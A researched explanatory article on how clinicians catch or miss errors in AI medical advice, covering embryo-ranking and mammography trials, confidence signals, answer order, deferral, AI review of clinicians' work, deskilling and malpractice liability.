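LOTUS is probably the trial behind Embryo Predict, a tool that scores still images of blastocysts. Alife Health (2026), the company that makes it, describes a randomised trial of 440 patients at seven US clinics but gives no pregnancy rates. According to the trial's registration, in Veeva's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool*, embryologists in one group used the AI alongside their usual grading, while those in the other used grading alone. This design is much closer to how clinics work, because the embryologist could overrule the AI. We could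 learn about error-catching from the trial only if researchers reported how often embryologists overruled the AI and what happened next.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared CHLOE Blast in August 2025 and Embryo Predict in May 2026 without waiting for proof that they lead to more births. It found each one "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. In *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* (Scientific American, 2026), embryologist Mina Alikani said that the evidence does not yet show superior results from AI.

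Better ranking may not have a large effect on live births. Dirican points out that ranking changes the order in which a patient receives her embryos but not which embryos she has. If she keeps going until she has used them all, a better ranking cannot give her more births in total, but it can spare her failed transfers, miscarriages and months of waiting. However, some patients stop after a failure or two because of the cost or the distress, and so never receive a good embryo that was ranked third.

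In a trial at the university hospital in Brussels, the clinic freezes all of a patient's embryos and transfers them one by one, in the order chosen by either an embryologist or iDAScore, according to FindATrial's *Automated AI ranking of embryos with iDAScore*. The main outcome is one that ranking can change, the average number of transfers needed for a pregnancy. The trial is due to enroll 1,325 patients and last 198 weeks, nearly four years, according to DecenTrialz's *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking*.

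A model can change before a trial of it is published. Illingworth and colleagues tested the first version of iDAScore, but by the time they published, Vitrolife had developed a second version using films of 181,428 embryos. A new version may rank a patient's embryos differently, and the old trial cannot show whether the new ranking is better. Dirican describes another ranking model, tested at several US clinics, whose performance depended on the quality of the imaging equipment. A model can therefore give the same ranking every time it analyzes the same film, yet rank the same embryos differently after an update or under another microscope.

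### What embryologists do with the advice

In 2021 Fitz and colleagues showed 14 embryologists 200 pairs of images of blastocysts with normal chromosomes. In each pair, one blastocyst had implanted after transfer and the other had not. On their own, the embryologists correctly picked the implanted one 65.5% of the time. When they later saw the same pairs with the AI's choice marked, they were right 73.6% of the time. All 14 improved, whatever their experience.

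The AI had scored about 75% in an earlier test. If it did as well on these pairs, the embryologists could have matched their assisted result by accepting every choice it made. The averages don't show how often the embryologists followed the AI when it was wrong. Since all of them saw the pairs without AI first, practice may account for some of the gain. The task was also artificial, because an embryologist in a clinic never knows that exactly one of two embryos will implant.

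Still, the design avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes. Fitz and colleagues used only embryos that clinics had already transferred, so they knew the outcome for both embryos in each pair. But this means that every embryo in the test had been judged good enough to transfer, so the method can't be used to study good embryos that clinics discard.

### Scores an embryologist could check

Some tools measure the features that embryologists already use. BlastAssist, which Yang and colleagues described in 2024, is a set of neural networks that measure features in time-lapse films, such as when the cells divide, how evenly sized they are and how much of the embryo has fragmented. Yang and colleagues found that it measured such features at least as well as embryologists. If it records that an embryo reached four cells at 38 hours, an embryologist can go to that point in the film and count. If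 she finds three cells and a fragment, she has caught an error and knows the right value.

This helps with misread films more than with bad rankings. Even with correct measurements, she can't tell whether early division should count for more than even cells, and nobody knows the right weights. She can see how many points a score gives each feature, but if one weight is slightly wrong, she would need thousands of transfers to find out. The advantage of a points score is that a clinic or researcher with that many results could test the weight and change it.

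In embryo selection, a readable model may be about as accurate as an opaque one. KIDScore, another Vitrolife product, relies on timings and features that an embryologist marks on the film, so she can check its inputs. Dirican reports that the first version of iDAScore ranked embryos about as well as KIDScore did. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* (2023) says that opaque models have done worse than more readable ones. But conclusions drawn from old records can easily change in a trial, as happened with the earlier review that favoured AI in general. Like iDAScore, KIDScore has not been shown to improve on embryologists. A randomised trial in 2022 found no difference in ongoing pregnancies between KIDScore and ordinary grading.

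At one clinic in 2021 and 2022, embryos implanted more often when embryologists followed the rankings of an interpretable model (81%) than when they used Gardner grades (68%). But the patients chose which group to join, so the difference may reflect differences between the patients in each group.

The iDAScore trial comes closest to a randomised comparison between readable and opaque methods. The embryologists applied a written rule to visible grades, and anyone in the laboratory could have followed its steps. The rule did at least as well as a neural network trained on more than 100,000 films. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that using one rule at every clinic may have helped to raise the pregnancy rate.

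No published study appears to have tested whether embryologists catch more errors with a readable embryo model than with an opaque one. Researchers could run such a study without waiting for births by planting known errors, such as a film from the wrong embryo, a wrong fertilisation time or a bubble counted as a cell. They could show half of the embryologists only the final score and the other half the measurements behind it. To test whether embryologists catch wrong rankings of healthy-looking embryos, researchers could reuse Fitz and colleagues' embryo pairs.

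## Warnings, second opinions and the order of work

A hospital usually can't inspect how a model works, but it can decide what else the clinician sees and when. It can show her how confident the model is, have other software check the model's answer, or ask for her diagnosis before showing her the model's. It can also have the model handle some patients alone or check her work.

### Confidence signals

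The emergency doctor could use a score of 0.87 to decide how carefully to check the pneumonia label if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The table shows 1,000 answers from each of two invented models.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 200 |
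| 95% | 600 | 570 | 510 |

Suppose a doctor double-checks every answer with a confidence below 90%. With the calibrated model, she reviews 400 answers and has a chance to catch 100 of its 130 errors. The other 30 come with 95% confidence, so she doesn't check them. With the overconfident model, she misses 90 of the 240 errors for the same reason. When a wrong answer comes with high confidence, she checks other cases instead.

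Good calibration isn't enough to make the signal useful. A model that is right 87% of the time could attach "87%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor couldn't tell which answers to check. Calibration is also an average. The calibrated model's 600 most confident answers could include 50 for patients with old lung scarring, of which only 30 are right, and the table would look the same. A model that is calibrated in one hospital also may not be in the next, as Zech and colleagues found with pneumonia.

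### A traffic light built from three models

A hospital can also ask several models to rate an answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. As in the group's earlier planted-error trial, each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. This trial used ChatGPT-5.1.

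The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three models gave 100%, and orange in between.

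Physicians who saw the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the light might recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The score covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the gain does not measure how many more errors physicians caught. Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the effect.

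Red lights would be less reliable in practice than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. If the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of red lights would mark a real error at the trial's error rate, but only 47% would with a model that is right 90% of the time. A doctor who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop paying attention to the red lights.

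A warning that relies on other models to check a recommendation fails when those models share the error. If each of three models approves 20% of wrong recommendations and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three make their errors on the same cases, the figure is 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since developers train them on much of the same text.

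The trial was a fairly easy test in this respect. GPT-5.1 gave the advice and was also one of the three raters, but the researchers had planted the errors it was rating. It may well approve its own spontaneous mistakes more readily. The raters also saw the recommendation they were rating, and language models in Afolabi and colleagues' tests usually adopted a wrong answer when the prompt named it as correct. It might be safer to have each model diagnose the case from scratch and show a red light when the diagnoses differ. Even then, if all three models tended to mistake fluid for infection, the emergency doctor would see no warning and might give up her own correct diagnosis.

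### Who answers first

A clinician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's cannot anchor on the model's diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of work with 70 US physicians, using a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work alongside a doctor. One group gave the model each written case and saw its diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, then showed the model the case and their answers, which they could revise. In both groups, the model could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and briefly critiqued each.

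| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before they saw the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores (3.0 points higher, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

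The trial only weakly supports showing the AI's answer first. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so physicians would tend to score better the more closely they followed it. The trial does not show which order helps more when the advice is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

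Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the improvement. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores (76% with it and 74% without), according to Sánchez. But 32% of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

If the physician answers first, the model's answer may not be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it was not. This content steering happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. Software could prevent it by recording the physician's answer and running the model on the case alone.

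Earlier experiments tested more directly whether people rely less on AI when they commit to an answer first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), lay people received advice about meals from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the advice, but they liked the most effective designs least.

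Relying less on the model helps only if the clinician becomes more selective about which of its answers she rejects. Suppose that giving her own answer before seeing the model's raises the share of its errors she corrects from 30% to 45%, but also raises the share of its correct answers she overrides from 2% to 6%. If the model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, she would correct 15 more errors but introduce 36 new ones.

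In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the six who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds (723 against 631), or about 15%. Answering first also gives the hospital a record of the physician's initial judgment, which it needs to measure how often the advice misleads her.

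### Letting the model decide some cases

In an arrangement called deferral, the model decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment suggests why this might work. Their model did better than radiologists on some films and worse on others, depending on the probability it gave.

If the model keeps a share s of the cases, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

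accuracy = s × (model's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − s) × (clinicians' accuracy on the rest)

Suppose a model that would get 900 of 1,000 films right keeps the 700 it is most confident about and passes the other 300 to clinicians. It gets 686 of its 700 right, and would have got 214 of the other 300 right, or 71%. If clinicians get 255 of those 300 right, the total rises to 941. The gain depends on clinicians doing better than the model on the films it passes on. If those films are hard for everyone and clinicians get only 70% right, the total is 896, slightly worse than the model alone.

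Under deferral, the 14 errors among the films that the model keeps also go uncaught, because nobody else reads those films. If the hospital let the model decide whenever its score was above 0.85, the emergency doctor's patient would be recorded as having pneumonia without anyone asking the doctor's opinion.

A developer can try to divide cases between the model and clinicians more effectively than a single threshold does. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The model learned from pathologists' strengths and weaknesses so that it could focus on the cases they found hardest and hand over those they were better at. This division would need updating whenever the model or the pathologists changed.

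Some systems give results that no specialist checks at the clinic. Sánchez describes a trial of one that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. Among 900 people, it found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About 13 of every 100 people with the disease were wrongly cleared.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each method found.

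In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammography examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every examination, and a second read only the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw Transpara's marks on suspicious spots only after they had finished reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years.

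| Outcome | Screening with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

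With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be chance (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

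Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer appeared later, so the rise in sensitivity came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of the 76 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

For a health service, MASAI is a strong reason to use AI in this way. It doesn't show that radiologists catch the model's errors, because total detection can rise while they catch fewer of them. Suppose there are 100 cancers, and the AI flags 80 and misses 20:

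| Cancers | Radiologists find without AI | Radiologists find with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the AI flags | 60 | 74 |
| 20 that the AI misses | 14 | 7 |
| **All 100** | **74** | **81** |

In this invented example, the totals are close to MASAI's real sensitivities, but the radiologists find only half as many of the cancers that the AI misses. The drop is about as large as the one in the small British eye-tracking study. MASAI's lead researcher, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, 2026) that her team was still studying how the AI affects radiologists. The team is running the same model on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read examinations with similar scores in the two groups.

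The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. Many may not have been. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme showed nothing abnormal on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. A model can also flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place on her mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the site of the cancer in 16 of 46 cases and a different site in 11. A radiologist who correctly dismissed one of those 11 marks could still have missed the cancer.

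Radiologists in MASAI rejected many of the AI's alarms. The AI gave 655 examinations an extra-high risk score, and radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9%. This helped keep false alarms low, but some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that radiologists may dismiss AI flags too readily. Radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women separately, and any examination that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. A 2025 analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, found that the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whose examinations only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women whose examinations only one radiologist had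 flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer.

Those cancer rates are not directly comparable, because radiologists who recall few women pick the most suspicious cases. Counting cancers per flag avoids that problem. For every 1,000 flags, recalls led to about ten cancer diagnoses when the AI raised the flag and five when a radiologist did. So the AI's flags deserved at least as much attention as the radiologists', although its findings may also have been harder for people to see.

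### The case for separate roles

In *Beyond Assistance*, Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) argue that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task, because radiologists with AI often do no better than the AI alone. In one arrangement they propose, AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and AI then drafts the report. In a third, software assigns some cases to AI alone, some to a radiologist alone, and the rest to both.

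Separating clinicians' work from the model's would keep radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Clinicians would also not have to supervise a model that is nearly always right, a task people do badly.

The MASAI researchers favour closer cooperation. They showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping to make them more alert when scores were high and less likely to raise false alarms when scores were low. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their way of combining AI with radiologists may partly explain their larger gain, though the software also differed.

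The MASAI results are also a reason for radiologists to keep the final decision. If every examination that scored 10 had led straight to a recall, 3,800 women would have been called back instead of 1,110. If the AI alone had handled the examinations that scored below 10, some cancers could have been missed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. At that rate, about 34 of the 262 screen-detected cancers in MASAI's control group would have scored below 10, and nobody would have read those mammograms. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), an AI missed some cancers that people found, but it found about as many that people had missed.

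The share of the work a hospital can safely hand over therefore depends on how often the model is wrong on the cases it handles alone. Because clinicians never see those cases, the hospital would have to measure the error rate by sending a random sample of them to radiologists who don't know the model's answer.

### When the model checks the clinician

Clinicians and models can also swap roles, so that the clinician decides and the model looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used GPT-4o to build a tool for this called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

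*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the decision remains hers.

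Penda had to work out when the software should interrupt officers. In the first version, officers pressed a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. During testing of the second version, the software checked the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history came up so often that officers would have learned to ignore alerts, so Penda made the rules more lenient.

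The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with AI Consult. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounted to one fewer visit with such an error in every 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, which was not a significant difference. The study's authors included employees of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The reviewers judged care from the officers' notes, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care.

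In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit was probably modest.

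Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with AI Consult. But prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not measurably improve, nor did diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. Most alerts were sound, so the larger problem was that officers often did not fully follow good advice. Still, one officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist.

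Reversing the roles makes the model's mistakes less dangerous. If AI Consult misses an error, the patient gets the care the officer had planned. If it raises a false alarm, the officer can compare it with her own diagnosis. But AI Consult can only check what she has typed. If she never looks at a patient's ankles, she will not record that they are swollen, and the model's output may then support a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia. Her diagnosis is also part of the model's input, which leaves room for content steering.

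Green ticks may make officers less careful over time, and neither study measured how many mistakes got a green tick. In the first study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the officers were learning to avoid mistakes. The officers may also have been learning to write notes that don't trigger the alert.

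## Checking advice in daily practice, and what the law expects

Most of the catch rates reported so far come from vignette studies, in which clinicians typically saw a wrong answer in one of every two to five cases and had no other patients waiting. A doctor at work has some advantages over those participants. The emergency doctor can look at the man's ankles, ask whether he gets breathless lying flat and scan his heart, while a participant has only the facts the researchers wrote down. But she is short of time, many other alerts interrupt her, and she seldom sees the model fail.

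### One error a week

Suppose a model is wrong once in every 200 outputs and a clinician sees 40 a day. She will see an error about once in a five-day week, and more than a third of her weeks will contain none (0.995^200 = 37%). If she catches 40% of the errors, she will notice one about every two and a half weeks.

If a proper check takes two minutes, checking everything would take 80 minutes a day, or six hours and 40 minutes for each error the model makes. Few clinicians have that much time. A clinician also has to be very sure before she overrules a model that is so rarely wrong. If she caught 40% of its errors, she would still do more harm than good if she wrongly overrode more than about one in 500 of its right answers.

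AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less watchful when a model rarely errs, an effect called vigilance decrement. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that watchfulness is too unreliable to depend on and suggest designing systems to support it. Their paper is a commentary, and none of the planted-error experiments described earlier varied how often the advice was wrong. So we don't know how far a catch rate of 40% would fall if errors became 50 times rarer.

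### Alerts that are mostly false

Correct alerts are often rare. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review of studies by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the allergy and drug interaction warnings they got from ordinary software. This is not necessarily careless, because many such warnings don't matter for the particular patient.

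The sepsis model with an AUC of 0.63 had the same problem. Epic sells it to the many US hospitals that use its record-keeping software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they studied, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. The patient had sepsis in only 12% of those, so a nurse would usually have been right to dismiss an alert.

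The model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the patients it did identify. It flagged only 183 septic patients whose treatment was late, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic model's AUC was about 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

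The model's scores apparently reflected the doctors' own suspicions through the tests they ordered. This resembles content steering in a language model. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees a high sepsis score may feel that the software has confirmed her suspicion, even though the score is partly based on it.

### Errors in discharge summaries

A trial in a children's emergency department measured how many errors doctors caught in their normal work. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results, which the researchers released as a preprint in October 2026. They randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight language model that the hospital ran itself. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts that a doctor could edit before signing.

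| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The numbers are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, do not overlap. An unsupported statement, such as a fever the child never had, conflicts with what the doctor remembers, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can read well. For example, "NAD" can stand for "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress", and a doctor skimming the draft might accept either.

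Doctors in the trial caught 24 of the 44 errors (55%), while the junior clinicians in the simulated encounters that Ashoo describes caught 15.8%. The doctors in the trial may have done better because they had just examined the child, but the errors and the clinicians also differed.

No discrepancy left in the final records was rated as seriously consequential. But the trial included only 58 AI-drafted summaries, so it might have found no serious errors even if up to about 5% of such summaries contain one. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

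The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded the doctors were reviewing carefully. Yesil recommends comparing each original draft with the final record to find the errors doctors left in.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Clinicians who work with AI every day may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video.

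Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI for some other patients. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

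The comparison was not randomised, and Sánchez notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other change over time could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against blaming AI alone. A doctor who was busier or more tired after the change would also have found fewer adenomas.

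A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using GI Genius, a commercial detection system. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

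| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. But the less experienced doctors had gained an average of 17 months' practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for their group also includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

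Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues that, like the Polish study, measured doctors' unaided work after they had started using AI. It found no decline over three years, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists.

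The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, and only the Polish study suggests a loss while AI is in use. A temporary loss would still matter, because clinicians must catch a model's errors while they are using it.

Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 growths and a doctor finds half of the ten it misses. If her own detection fell by 21%, the relative drop in the Polish study, she would find four instead of five. The total would fall only from 95 to 94, so probably nobody would notice. The same would apply to diagnosis, where a doctor needs her own opinion of the case before she can suspect that the model's is wrong.

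### What mock jurors make of a disagreement

A doctor who suspects an error may hesitate to overrule the model if she could be sued for doing so. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people judged a radiologist accused of malpractice. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The participants read different versions of an AI's report on the same scan.

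| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which participants judged radiologists accused of mistakes. In one case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, although the radiologist had made the same mistake in every version of the case. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to blame a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right.

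The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow changes the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which involved 282 mock jurors and was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist decided there was none. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag already visible. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. If the two groups were about the same size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

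The second reading didn't help the patient, since the radiologist still missed the bleed, but it made the radiologist look more careful. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer, which researchers have tried as a protection against anchoring, may therefore also protect a radiologist in court. However, it takes more time, which a hospital may have bought the AI to save.

These studies concern doctors who wrongly rejected a correct alarm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had earlier asked 2,000 US adults about treatment advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated that experiment with new participants in 2023. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who had been harmed by her chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended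 either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave (ratings by US adults) | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

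The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29 points. A doctor who departed from normal practice on the AI's advice was therefore judged slightly more leniently than one who kept to normal practice against it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians to rate doctors who had followed or rejected an AI's advice to use the standard dose. Doctors who followed the advice received an average rating of 6.03, compared with 5.31 for those who rejected it. Physicians, too, may judge a colleague more harshly for overruling an AI.

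### The incentive to defer

Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, F the harm from following a false alarm and M the harm from dismissing a true one. Following the alarm does less harm on average when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed brain bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, a radiologist should order a scan for any alarm with more than a 4.8% chance of being right (1/21). If fear of a lawsuit doubles the weight she gives to a missed bleed, the threshold falls to 2.4% (1/41). She would then order scans for alarms with a 3% chance of being right, even though, on these assumptions, those scans do patients more harm than good. Grayson Baird, who worked on the *Nature Health* study, warns that patients bear the discomfort and anxiety of such tests and everyone shares the cost.

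Some of this caution could be useful. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists may have dismissed the AI's flags too readily, and fear of a lawsuit would make them less likely to do so. But that fear would not help them find what the AI misses. Participants in the Brown-led study were, if anything, slightly more lenient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed.

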